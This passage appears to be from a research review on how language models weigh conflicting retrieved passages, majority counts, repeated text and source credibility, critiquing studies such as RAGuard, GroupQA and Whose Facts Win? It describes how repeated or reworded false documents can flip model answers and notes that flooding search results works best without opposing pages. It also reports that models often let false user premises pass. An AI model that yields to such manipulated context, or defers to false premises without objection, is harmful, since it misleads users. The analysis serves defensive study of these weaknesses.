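| Llama2-7B | 34.6% | 58.4% | 83.7% | 70.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama2-70B | 21.6% | 58.4% | 72.9% | 48.7% | 80.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 29.5% | 45.9% | 74.6% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.5% | 51.7% | 87.7% | 52.0% | 59.3% |

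On PopQA, every model chose its stored answer over the contradicting one more often when most passages supported the stored answer than when most contradicted it. The increases ranged from 38 to 56 percentage points. Xie and colleagues conclude that models "follow the herd". But GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B still gave their stored answers about half the time when contradicting passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one.

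The conclusion fits StrategyQA less well. When two passages contradicted a model's stored answer and one supported it, five of the eight models still gave the stored answer more often than the answer in the two contradicting passages. PaLM2 replied "uncertain" 49.0% of the time in this condition, so its ratio of 52.9% describes only about half of its replies. Vicuna-7B's answers hardly changed with the number of passages on each side.

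Whether the models followed the count too readily depends on how sure they were beforehand. If all passages are independent and equally strong, each supporting passage cancels a contradicting one, so the yardstick from the first section depends only on how many more passages one side has. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of its stored answer and treats each passage as having a likelihood ratio of 3. Two passages against the answer and one for it would leave the reader 75% sure, so it should still give that answer. With this mix of passages, ChatGPT gave its stored answer 30.0% of the time on PopQA questions that Xie and colleagues had filtered for firm answers.

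### Two against two

By the same rule, two passages on each side should have the same effect as one on each side. ChatGPT's ratio on PopQA instead rose from 43.0% to 63.3%, because the second supporting passage raised it more than the second contradicting passage lowered it. When the contradicting passage was added first, the ratio fell by 13.0 points, then rose by 33.3 with the supporting passage. When the supporting passage was added first, the ratio rose by 43.2 points, then fell by 22.9 with the contradicting passage. GPT-4 showed the same imbalance, with a second supporting passage raising the ratio by about 25 points and a second contradicting one lowering it by about 15.

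Xie and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The added Wikipedia text, which always supported the correct answer, could also explain it, as the previous section noted.

A simple preference for the Wikipedia passages can't explain the rise in every model. Llama2-7B answered only 24.1% of the original 14,267 questions correctly. Even if all of those questions survived the filtering, they would make up only 43% of the 8,027 that remained. The Wikipedia passage therefore contradicted the stored answer on most questions. A model that favored it should have had a lower ratio, but Llama2-7B's rose from 58.4% to 65.1%. The same argument applies to Qwen-7B by a narrow margin, since at least 51% of its stored answers were wrong.

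The opposite preference could explain both cases. Tan and colleagues found that models favored generated passages over retrieved Wikipedia text. When the stored answer was wrong, the contradicting side gained a Wikipedia passage and the supporting side gained a generated one, which may have been more persuasive. The effect could go either way for ChatGPT, which answered about as many questions correctly as incorrectly before filtering. Xie and colleagues could settle this by reporting results separately for right and wrong stored answers.

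The second passage may also have added more evidence on one side than on the other. When the stored answer was right, both contradicting passages were fabricated by the same method, while one supporting passage came from the model under test and the other from Wikipedia. A reader might reasonably give less weight to a second passage that resembles the first.

### When a count is good evidence

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If sources answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority of three sources is right 65% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 75% of the time. If each source is right only 40% of the time, adding sources makes the majority less accurate, and the majority of eleven is right 25% of the time.

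Counting sources helps when they are better than chance, make their mistakes independently and are about equally reliable. If their reliability differs, a fair reader should weight each one by its reliability instead. A source that is right 95% of the time, whichever answer is true, has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. The table shows what a reader with no prior opinion should conclude when such a source contradicts three weaker ones.

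| The three weaker sources | Their combined ratio | Probability that the single source is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 75% of the time | 27 | 41% |
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 3.4 | 85% |
| Copies of one source that is right 60% of the time | 1.5 | 93% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 0.3 | 98% |

Following three sources over one better source can therefore be reasonable, but it is a mistake when the three are much weaker or repeat each other. The next section covers tests that separate real agreement from repeated text.

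Agreement is also stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. Two people guessing who composed an opera will seldom agree by chance, whereas they often would on a true-or-false question. This might partly explain why the number of passages mattered more on PopQA, which asks for names, than on StrategyQA. However, the models chose from a short list of options on both, and the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

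### Three weak sources against one strong one

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, studied sources of unequal quality. They took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected its top ten Google results. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the claims. One of these was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The Iranian agency Mehr News reported this as fact, and the BBC contradicted it.

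Three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, a Qwen-2 model and Mistral-7B) answered the questions using the five most relevant paragraphs. Ge and colleagues then read 50 of Llama's wrong answers. They report that when three low-credibility sources supported one answer and a single authoritative source supported the other, Llama "frequently" chose the answer with three sources, but they don't say how many of the 50 cases were like this. Llama had background information on the sources in this test, so these errors weren't simply due to a lack of information about source quality.

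The study also tested explicit majority voting, in which a model answered from each paragraph separately and the most common answer was chosen. The scores suggest that voting rarely amplified misinformation, although Ge and colleagues write that it often does. Voting was 79.5% to 79.9% accurate on the 611 claims, and a system that always answered "no" would have scored 79.5%, because 486 of the claims were false. The accuracy and F1 scores together imply that voting produced a "yes" on only two to four claims. It therefore rejected practically every false claim and nearly all of the 125 true ones, possibly because the models answered "no" whenever a paragraph didn't settle the question.

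Other errors had nothing to do with how many passages supported each answer. When asked whether climate change had increased the frequency of hurricanes, Llama was given one source that said yes and another that said no, based on different data. It chose the answer from the source that shared more keywords with the question. This looks like the preference for relevance that Wan and colleagues found, which could also lead a model to follow three sources over one if the three match the question better.

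The claims were hard for people, too. Four language-technology researchers judged a sample of them with 49% accuracy, and often answered "unsure".

### One misleading post against several accurate ones

In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report the opposite pattern, in which a single misleading document prevailed over several accurate ones. Their dataset, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, all made by American presidential candidates, and 16,331 Reddit posts about them. To label each post, GPT-4 judged the claim from that post alone. The post counted as supporting if GPT-4's verdict matched PolitiFact's, misleading if the verdict was the opposite, and unrelated if the post didn't help either way.

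Zeng and colleagues tested eight models, warning them in the prompt that the context might be irrelevant or wrong. The table shows the accuracy of five of them.

| Model | No posts | 1 retrieved post | 5 retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
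| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |

Misleading posts clearly did harm when they were the only evidence, but the claim that one misleading post can outweigh several accurate ones rests on a single example. In the example, GPT-4o first called a true claim false. It corrected itself after reading a helpful post, then went back to "false" when a misleading post appeared alongside other helpful ones.

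Retrieving five posts instead of one raised the share of claims that came with at least one misleading post from 21.3% to 44.8%. Accuracy fell for four of the eight models and rose for the other four. It should have fallen for all eight if one misleading post generally outweighed the rest. DeepSeek R1 lost 9 points, so a single misleading post may well outweigh the others for some models, but not as a general rule.

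The GPT-4o example also differs from Ge and colleagues' cases in ways that could account for the result:

- GPT-4o had called the claim false before it read anything, so the misleading post agreed with its stored answer. In Xie and colleagues' terms, the post was a supporting passage outnumbered by contradicting ones, and GPT-4 kept its stored answer in half of such cases on PopQA.
- The misleading post had earned its label because GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict on this claim when it judged from that post alone. The helpful posts had passed no such test on this claim.
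- The search that produced the misleading post was for this particular claim. The helpful posts came from searches for other claims, so they were probably less relevant.

All three favored the lone post. In Ge and colleagues' cases, by contrast, nobody recorded what Llama would have answered without the paragraphs, so its stored answers may have agreed with the three weak sources or contradicted them.

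The two findings are compatible if a model adds up the influence of each passage and of its own stored answer. The model follows the larger number of passages when each has similar influence, as in Xie and colleagues' tests, where generated text supplied most of the evidence. It can follow a lone passage when that passage is much more relevant or matches what the model already believes. Triedman and Shmatikov's debates fit this account, since three arguments usually beat one, but a single argument for the Affordable Care Act was enough to reverse Llama 3.1 405B's position. A source's reliability should decide whether it outweighs three others, but none of these factors is a good guide to reliability.

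A direct test would keep one strong passage fixed, add weak opposing ones until the model changed its answer, and then repeat this for models with the opposite stored answer. Neither fact-checking study controlled the number of passages this way.

Ordinary web searches can produce more complicated disagreements than two passages against one. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConfRAG, a benchmark of 1,814 real questions with an average of 9.58 retrieved paragraphs each. Explicit contradictions appeared in 57.2% of the questions, compared with 19% of the claims in Ge and colleagues' collection, though the two teams chose their questions and defined conflict differently. ConfRAG tests whether a model can group the paragraphs by answer, report all the answers and give the reasons for each. It doesn't score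 which side the model picks. A model has to group the paragraphs before it can count or weigh the sides, and Yuan and colleagues report substantial gaps even in GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### How much each passage moves a model

Experiments that record only the final answer can't show whether a model gave each passage too much weight. Two studies ask for probabilities instead.

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with true explanations, then altered the explanations sentence by sentence. The table shows the models' stated confidence in their answers and their accuracy.

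| Evidence supplied | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| All the true sentences | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half the true sentences | 92.8% | 77.0% | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| All the true sentences, plus half as many false ones | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Only false counterparts of the true sentences | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |

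The false sentences had almost no effect as long as the true ones were there, so the fourth row looks like the second. If a false sentence counted as much as the true one it contradicts, adding half as many false sentences would cancel half of the true ones, and the fourth row would look like the third. In a further test, the false sentences still had almost no effect when there were as many of them as true ones.

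So the number of sentences alone did not determine either model's answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that models favor evidence that agrees with their stored knowledge. That may be good judgment, because a reader who knows some science can spot and rightly discount a false sentence. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 got only 7.8% right without evidence, so it had few stored answers to favor. Adding false sentences to the true explanation lowered its accuracy from 95.1% to 77.7%. GPT-4o, which got 24% right without evidence, fell only from 97% to 96%, perhaps because it could check the steps.

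The confidence figures are an imperfect test of Bayes' rule because they measure a model's confidence in whatever answer it gives, not in one fixed claim. If a model switched to a false answer and gave it with equal confidence, the figures would show no change, even though its confidence in the original answer had fallen sharply. The models' reduced confidence after reading only false sentences therefore doesn't measure how far they updated.

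*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* avoids this problem by asking repeatedly about the same hypothesis, such as whether a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in a particular line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 real results from related experiments and gives a new probability after each one. The weight of result number *k* is the change in the model's log odds:

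weight = log odds after *k* results − log odds after *k* − 1 results

Researchers can compare these weights, across many hypotheses, with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported, and summarize the comparison as a slope. A slope of 1 means that the model's updates were the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means that they were too large. Every model tested had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3 without written reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large on the log scale. When this model treated a result as having a likelihood ratio of 10, the outcomes justified a ratio of only about 1.35.

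Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than that, but they overreacted too. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to give accurate probabilities had the highest slope, 0.89, and was the only model whose margin of error included 1.

Qwen3 moved further toward the truth over 16 results than Claude Opus 5 did, but the slope shows that this wasn't because it judged individual results well. Its updates were usually in the right direction but far too big, so those in the wrong direction caused large errors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three-quarters of the time, but their probabilities were not significantly more accurate, by the researchers' measure, than answering 50% every time.

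One of the tests resembles the case of one passage on each side. The researchers paired a result that supported the hypothesis with a matched result that opposed it, and compared the effect of the pair with the sum of the two separate effects. Under Bayes' rule, as they apply it, the two should be equal. For Qwen3 without written reasoning, they differed by 7.54 decibans (a deciban value is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio), equivalent to a likelihood ratio of nearly 6 that no evidence accounts for. Training brought the gap below 1 deciban. Errors as large as the one before training make it risky to infer a bias from how a model responds to a balanced pair.

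Overreacting to each passage could also make a model follow the majority too strongly, even if it never counts passages. Three independent results that each deserve a likelihood ratio of 1.35 should together move a reader from 50% to about 71%. A model that treats each ratio as 10 would go to 99.9%. The overreaction was measured on structured laboratory results rather than web pages arguing for an answer, and its size may be quite different for ordinary text. But if models overreact to each passage of ordinary text as well, a small majority of weak sources would be enough to make them nearly certain.

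## Repetition without independent evidence

When two of three passages support an answer, that answer has more sources behind it and also takes up more of the prompt. Xie and colleagues' tests can't separate these two factors, because each extra passage added both a source and more text. Only the sources should matter to a fair reader, since a copy of a passage adds no evidence. A *repetition effect* occurs when models adopt a claim more often because it is repeated without new evidence. If models show this effect, someone can spread a false claim by repeating it, without adding sources.

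### One source shown twice

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the sources and the facts in *Whose Facts Win?* to separate the effect of a source from the effect of the text. They started with 373 fictional people, places, organizations and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to something equally plausible. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, Sarah Kim, a small business owner of "Evendese" nationality, has a birth date of October 15, 1986 in one table and August 14, 1987 in the other. No model can have stored her birthday, so the models can't use stored knowledge to choose between the tables. When the tables had no sources, the 13 open-weight models chose the altered detail between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time.

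The researchers then put a source in each table's heading. It could be a government office (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), a newspaper, a private person or a social media user. The model answered a multiple-choice question with A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability of each. They ran every pair in both orders, because many of the models strongly favored one position. Their measure is:

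source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | same tables without sources)

Each P is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. If a model gives A 50% without sources, and 60% when A comes from a registry and B from a newspaper, its preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all pairs.

Every model preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. The circulation preference disappeared when the researchers relabeled the numbers as article IDs, so the models weren't simply favoring larger numbers.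 Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

This is a reasonable default ranking, but repetition could reverse it. Schuster and colleagues set a government table against a social media one, then strengthened the social media side by adding a second user with an identical table, crediting a second user on the existing table, or showing the first user's table twice. The table below gives the average change in source preference, in percentage points, from a baseline of one table on each side.

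| Social media side | One table | Two identical tables |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 0 (starting point) | 30.04 |
| Two users | 6.17 | 33.90 |

All the models favored the social media answer when its table appeared twice, whether the copies came from one user or two. When two users shared a single table, the models favored the government's answer.

If the models weighed evidence fairly, the two entries in the bottom row would be equal, because the same two users make the same claim in both, and the entry for one user's repeated table would be zero. Instead, the models responded mostly to the amount of text. A second table raised the average change by roughly 28 to 30 points, while a second user raised it by only 4 to 6. These differences are approximate because the entries are averages of absolute changes.

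Random copying may explain some of this shift. A model that copied its answer from one of the three tables at random would give the repeated answer two-thirds of the time instead of half, a rise of about 17 points. The actual shift averaged nearly twice that, so random copying can't explain all of it.

Repeating a table with no source also reversed most models' preference for sourced information. The smallest Gemma model, Gemma-3-4B, preferred a government table to an unsourced one by 29.6 points, but showing the unsourced table twice moved it 45.9 points the other way. It initially preferred the government to a social media user by only 3.4 points, so there was little preference to reverse for that pair. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source, which suggests that the models still took sources into account. Prompts warning against repetition helped, but usually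 not enough (a later section covers remedies).

The forced choice limits what these results show. The models had to pick A or B immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and couldn't answer that the tables don't settle Sarah Kim's birthday, as a careful reader might. For the ranking experiments, Schuster and colleagues also tried adding the option "Can't be answered". With sources shown, nine of the 13 models gave this option a probability of about 12% or less, but Llama-3.1-70B and three of the Qwen2.5 models gave it between 40% and 56%. The repetition experiments didn't include this option. If they had, some of the larger models might have declined to answer instead of following the repeated post.

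Unlike ordinary retrieved text, the tables also leave out style and argument, and the repeated table is an exact copy that software could easily remove. Schuster and colleagues point this out, and add that removing duplicates is harder in realistic systems. The competing claims are equally plausible and the model has no stored answer, so nothing else in the prompt favors either claim. Repetition may well have less effect when a model has a stored answer or one of the claims is absurd.

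### Rewording a real document

On the web, the same claim more often reappears in different words. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, a single-author preprint, tests this kind of repetition with real documents. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 documents from Google searches. Each question has about nine documents, split almost evenly between yes and no, and the models saw the most relevant paragraph of each document.

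In the main test, every document opposed the answer the model had given on its own. The researcher increased the number of documents, up to ten, and recorded whether the answer changed and how many documents that took. The documents were either distinct or rewordings of a single one, which a GPT-4o model had written. The results are averages over 200 questions.

| Model | Flip rate, distinct | Flip rate, reworded | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, reworded |
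|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Rewordings reversed more answers than distinct documents in all four models. According to the preprint, distinct documents did better when there were only one or two, but rewordings overtook them as the number grew. The preprint concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus.

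The evidence for that is weaker than the table suggests, for at least two reasons. First, GroupQA has only four or five documents on each side of a typical question, while a language model can reword a document as often as needed. Unless the 200 questions had unusually many documents, the distinct documents would often have run out well before ten, and that alone could let the rewordings overtake them.

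Second, a language model wrote the rewordings, while the distinct documents were paragraphs taken from web pages. Some of them were poor evidence. One of the "no" documents on whether diamond mining helps local economies is little more than a reference to a journal article on mining and rice farming in Liberia. Tan and colleagues' models favored generated text over retrieved text, and GroupQA's models may have done the same. A fairer comparison would reword the distinct documents too, and use as many of them as there are rewordings of a single document.

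The average number of documents needed is also hard to compare, because it includes only the answers that changed. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, rewordings changed the answer on about 9% more of the questions. If those extra changes took just under six documents on average, they would explain the whole difference between 1.52 and 2.01.

Even so, the results show that rewordings of a single document can reverse most of a model's answers on contested questions. Ideally, rewordings after the first would have almost no effect. But it took about two on average to change an answer, so many answers changed only after the model had read the same argument more than once.

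Repetition had less effect when the model started with one document on each side. In that setting, distinct documents had more effect on Llama-3.1-70B than rewordings did, though rewordings still had the stronger effect on smaller models in some cases. If this holds more generally, flooding search results with copies should work best when they include no opposing page.

The preprint also reports that reasoning step by step changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But the prompt placed this reasoning after the answer, and a model may simply defend an answer it has given. Shifts in opposite directions would also cancel out in the average. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

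The preprint's claim that larger models resist evidence more has a similar problem. It measures resistance by how far the documents move the probability of "yes". Across ten Llama and Qwen models, it fits this curve:

average shift = 0.180 × (billions of weights)^−0.097

The curve falls from 0.18 for a model with 1 billion weights to about 0.12 for one with 70 billion, and it explains less than half of the variation. Elsewhere, the preprint gives Llama-3.1-70B a shift of only 0.0074, though this model reversed 12.1% of its answers across the dataset. That shift closely matches the difference between the model's average probability of "yes" without documents (68.1%) and with them (68.8%). Opposite shifts again cancel out in these averages, so the small difference isn't evidence that the model ignored the documents.

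The tendency to keep an answer when the supporting document came first, mentioned earlier, was small, at 3.5% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Asking a model which document mattered most doesn't reliably reveal these influences. The researcher removed each document in turn to find the one that changed Llama-3.1-70B's answer most. When asked, the model named that document on only 26% of questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine documents.

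The questions in GroupQA are contested, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. None of the four models in the table was among the most capable available in 2026. Schuster and colleagues give cleaner evidence that models respond to repetition itself, while the GroupQA results suggest that the effect doesn't require exact copies.

### One claim repeated in a long text

Repetition can also occur inside a single document. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, inserted three contradictory statements, none of them correct, into Wikipedia excerpts of about 5,000 words. For example, the capital of the invented country Xaltruvia was Dralveth in one statement, Fyrundell in another and Zequarith in the third. The researchers varied where the statements appeared and included each one once, twice or five times.

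They report odds ratios, which measure how much repetition multiplied the odds that a model would choose a name. If the three names are otherwise equally likely to be chosen, an odds ratio of *k* means that the model chooses the repeated name in *k*/(*k* + 2) of cases. A ratio of 1 gives 33%, a ratio of 5 gives 71% and a ratio of 20 gives 91%. The table shows the ratios for a baseline layout, in which the statements followed each other at the start of the text.

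| Model | Stated twice | Stated five times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.86 | 21.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.04 | 5.64 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.48 | 8.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.83 | 25.89 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.33 | 7.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.79 | 12.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.42 | 63.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.38 | 28.39 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.51 | 9.96 |

(The ratios for the two GPT models come from their written answers, and the rest from the probabilities that the models assigned to each name. GPT-4.1-nano's 1.51 is not statistically significant.)

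For most of these models, the second mention produced most of the effect of repetition. If every extra mention multiplied the odds by the same amount, as independent evidence of equal strength would, Qwen2.5-3B's odds ratio would rise from 17.86 for one extra mention to about 100,000 for four. The measured ratio for four was 21.19. In three of the models, five mentions had a smaller effect than two. These models therefore weren't counting each mention as new independent evidence, but a single repeat was enough to change many of their choices.

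The effect also appeared with other invented names, other subjects and real countries. It has some justification, because repetition within a document can be weak evidence of what its author meant, though not of whether the author is right. If one document gives a capital as Dralveth five times and as Fyrundell once, the single Fyrundell might be a slip, and an author is unlikely to make the same slip five times. This justification doesn't apply to Schuster and colleagues' repeated tables, because both sides are internally consistent.

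Position mattered too, but its effect varied by model. Kurfalı and Östling's abstract lists recency among the consistent biases, yet their detailed results show no general preference for the last statement. When all three statements appeared together at the start, Llama-3.1-8B's odds of choosing the third were 0.12 times its odds of choosing the first. When the statements were spread out near the end of the text, this ratio was about 14. The names also influenced the choice. In the baseline layout, Llama-3.1-8B strongly disfavored Zequarith as a capital, while Qwen2.5-3B preferred it to Dralveth.

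The models seldom pointed out the contradiction. When they answered freely, they gave a single name 82.6% of the time, mentioned more than one 14.2% of the time and declined to answer or expressed uncertainty in the remaining 3.1%. In a pilot with 50 texts, however, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction and typically refused to choose. The researchers didn't test these two models further, so there are no odds ratios for them.

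*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models also usually failed to mention conflicts in texts of about 1,000 and 25,000 words. Its prompt told models to answer with only a name, which discourages mentioning a conflict, but models still did not mention most conflicts when the researchers removed that instruction. The GroupQA models, by contrast, detected conflicts about 90% of the time when the researcher tested for this directly. The studies used different models, and GroupQA's passages were much shorter, but together the results suggest that a model may be able to recognize a contradiction and still not mention it.

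### The illusory truth effect in people and models

Repetition also influences people, who tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. This is called the *illusory truth effect*. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977, as Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák recount in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026). College students rated 60 statements across three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements appearing again in later sessions. The students gave the repeated statements higher ratings, whether or not the statements were true. Later experiments found the effect with fake news, and even with claims that contradicted what people already knew.

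The usual explanation is that people process a familiar statement more easily (fluency) and take that ease as a sign of truth. More repetitions strengthen the effect, and a longer delay weakens it. The effect disappears if people judge the statement's truth when they first encounter it.

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 people with 1,000 participants simulated by text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model that predates current assistants. The study used 100 statements, including "London is closer to New York than to Rome" and "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant first rated some of the statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, then rated a second set that included some from the first.

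The researchers modeled the change in a statement's average rating as:

new rating = old rating + offset + tilt × (old rating − 3.5)

Ratings ran from 1 to 6, so the offset is the change for a statement rated at the midpoint, 3.5. A negative tilt means the increase is larger for statements that people or the model initially doubted. When truth ratings followed an earlier rating of a different kind, people had an offset of 0.26 and a tilt of −0.15, while GPT-3 had 0.54 and −0.18. A statement initially rated 2 would therefore gain about 0.5 points among people and 0.8 in GPT-3. One initially rated 5 would gain almost nothing among people and about 0.3 in GPT-3.

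Neither people nor GPT-3 gave statements higher ratings for interest, importance or sentiment after seeing them before. An increase in truth ratings alone suggests a more specific effect than *mere exposure*, in which familiarity also raises other ratings, such as liking.

When the first rating was also for truth, the increase disappeared in both people and GPT-3. Griffin and colleagues count this as another similarity, but it may be superficial. GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so the second prompt repeated each statement along with the model's earlier rating. If that was a truth rating, GPT-3 could copy it, whereas people were not shown their earlier ratings.

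Bouleimen and colleagues tested whether the result holds for newer models. Using the same 100 statements, they told each model to act as a social media user who reads five feeds of four posts and comments on, reshares or ignores each post. One statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones, based on about 336,000 ratings.

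| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

They conclude that only Gemma shows a clear illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They classify Qwen's results as mere exposure, because all its ratings rose and importance rose most. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly.

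The distinction between Gemma and Qwen isn't very firm. A second analysis, using the same kind of equation as Griffin and colleagues, gave Gemma nearly equal offsets for truth (0.87) and importance (0.88). The distinction also matters little for false passages, because both models rated a repeated claim about one point truer, which could mislead a user whether or not the model also rated the claim more important.

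A tendency to rate repeated claims as truer isn't a general property of language models. The four models differed considerably, and GPT-5-nano seems not to have the tendency in this setting. The surrounding posts also affected the ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for about a quarter of the variation, and differences between the statements accounted for about another quarter. All four models are small, and the experiment compared five appearances with none, so it can't show whether five appearances had more effect than one.

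Three of these studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and repetition influenced which answer it gave much more than how true it rated a claim. When a claim appeared five times in a feed, the model's truth rating rose by only a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. But in Kurfalı and Östling's long texts, stating a name five times multiplied the model's odds of choosing it by 63, and in the third study the model followed the repeated social media table over the government's. In the feeds, the model rated one claim at a time, with no rival answer, while in the other two experiments it had to give one of several conflicting answers, with no stored knowledge to help it decide.

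## Whether adopting a claim means believing it

Repetition changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers far more than its truth ratings, so giving a claim as an answer isn't the same as judging it true. A model that answers "Néma" after reading the passage about the Kingdom of France might still treat the claim as false but go along with it. It might take the question to be about what the passage says, leaving open whether the passage is right. Or it might now consider Néma more likely to be the capital than it did before.

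Reading a text doesn't alter a model's weights, so any change in its assessment of a claim lasts only while the text is in the prompt. The model can therefore adopt a claim without believing it. The change can also be too small to affect the answer, in which case the model has moved toward believing the claim without adopting it.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) count a model as believing a fact if it acts as though the fact were true. They test how deep a belief goes in three ways, taken from a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally like something it knows. The table applies similar tests to the three kinds of adoption.

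| Test | Treats the claim as false | Defers to the text | Has changed its assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | Rejects it | Rejects it, or reports what the text says | Accepts it, or rates it more probable than before |
| Tell the model to use its own knowledge | Gives the stored answer | Gives the stored answer | May still give the claim |
| Challenge the claim without new evidence | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps it |
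| Read the model's internal activity | Registers falsity | May register nothing either way | Resembles the activity for a true claim |

Earlier results are relevant to the second row. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped adopting Jeripity Venkata's false claims when he told it to use its own knowledge and warned it of errors, so most of that adoption looks like deference. GPT-5.2 had trouble ignoring plausible passages even when it was supposed to, which is harder to explain as deference. The third row is weaker evidence, because models also abandon correct stored answers under pressure.

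### Rejecting a claim when asked, and letting it pass

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares how models treat the same falsehood when a user asks whether it is true and when the user asks for something else. The researchers turned exam questions into statements such as "Beijing is the capital of Japan". They used 179 questions in each of five languages (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba), with three false statements and one true one per question, for a total of 2,685 false statements and 895 true ones.

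They put each statement into three kinds of prompt:

- A user asks whether the statement is true.
- A student preparing for an exam asks for search terms or resources related to the statement.
- A professor asks for academic papers related to it.

The student or the professor might credit the statement to a friend or the internet, or give no source. The student might instead credit a textbook or a teacher, and the professor might credit their own research or a colleague. The seven models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 4, two sizes of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 E4B and Aya Expanse 32B.

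Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then marked the phrases in each reply that rejected the statement, either openly ("is false") or indirectly ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), and those that praised or confirmed it. Its agreement with native speakers ranged from 0.67 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the speakers' agreement with each other ranged from 0.80 to 0.89.

Only 65.3% of replies to the student and the professor contained any pushback. Models generally pushed back more when the user asked for verification, though the difference was small for the Qwen models. They pushed back less on a statement credited to a textbook than on one credited to a friend. When they did object, they tended to be less direct if the source had more authority.

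A model that rejects a statement when asked, then recommends reading on it as if it were sound, probably hasn't changed its assessment. It has answered the request without challenging the premise. (A later section describes research agents that adopt claims their own models can identify as false.) But a list of search terms doesn't assert anything, so providing one without objecting isn't adoption in the strict sense. The labels also cover only phrases that comment on the statement, so a reply that gives the correct fact without mentioning the user's mistake would count as having no pushback.

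The textbook effect could come from deference or from the model judging the claim more likely to be true. Textbooks are right more often than friends, so a fair reader should find the claim more probable when it comes from a textbook. The verification prompt never named a source. Asking "My textbook says this; is it true?" would help separate the two explanations, since a model that merely avoids contradicting a textbook might still give the correct verdict when asked for one.

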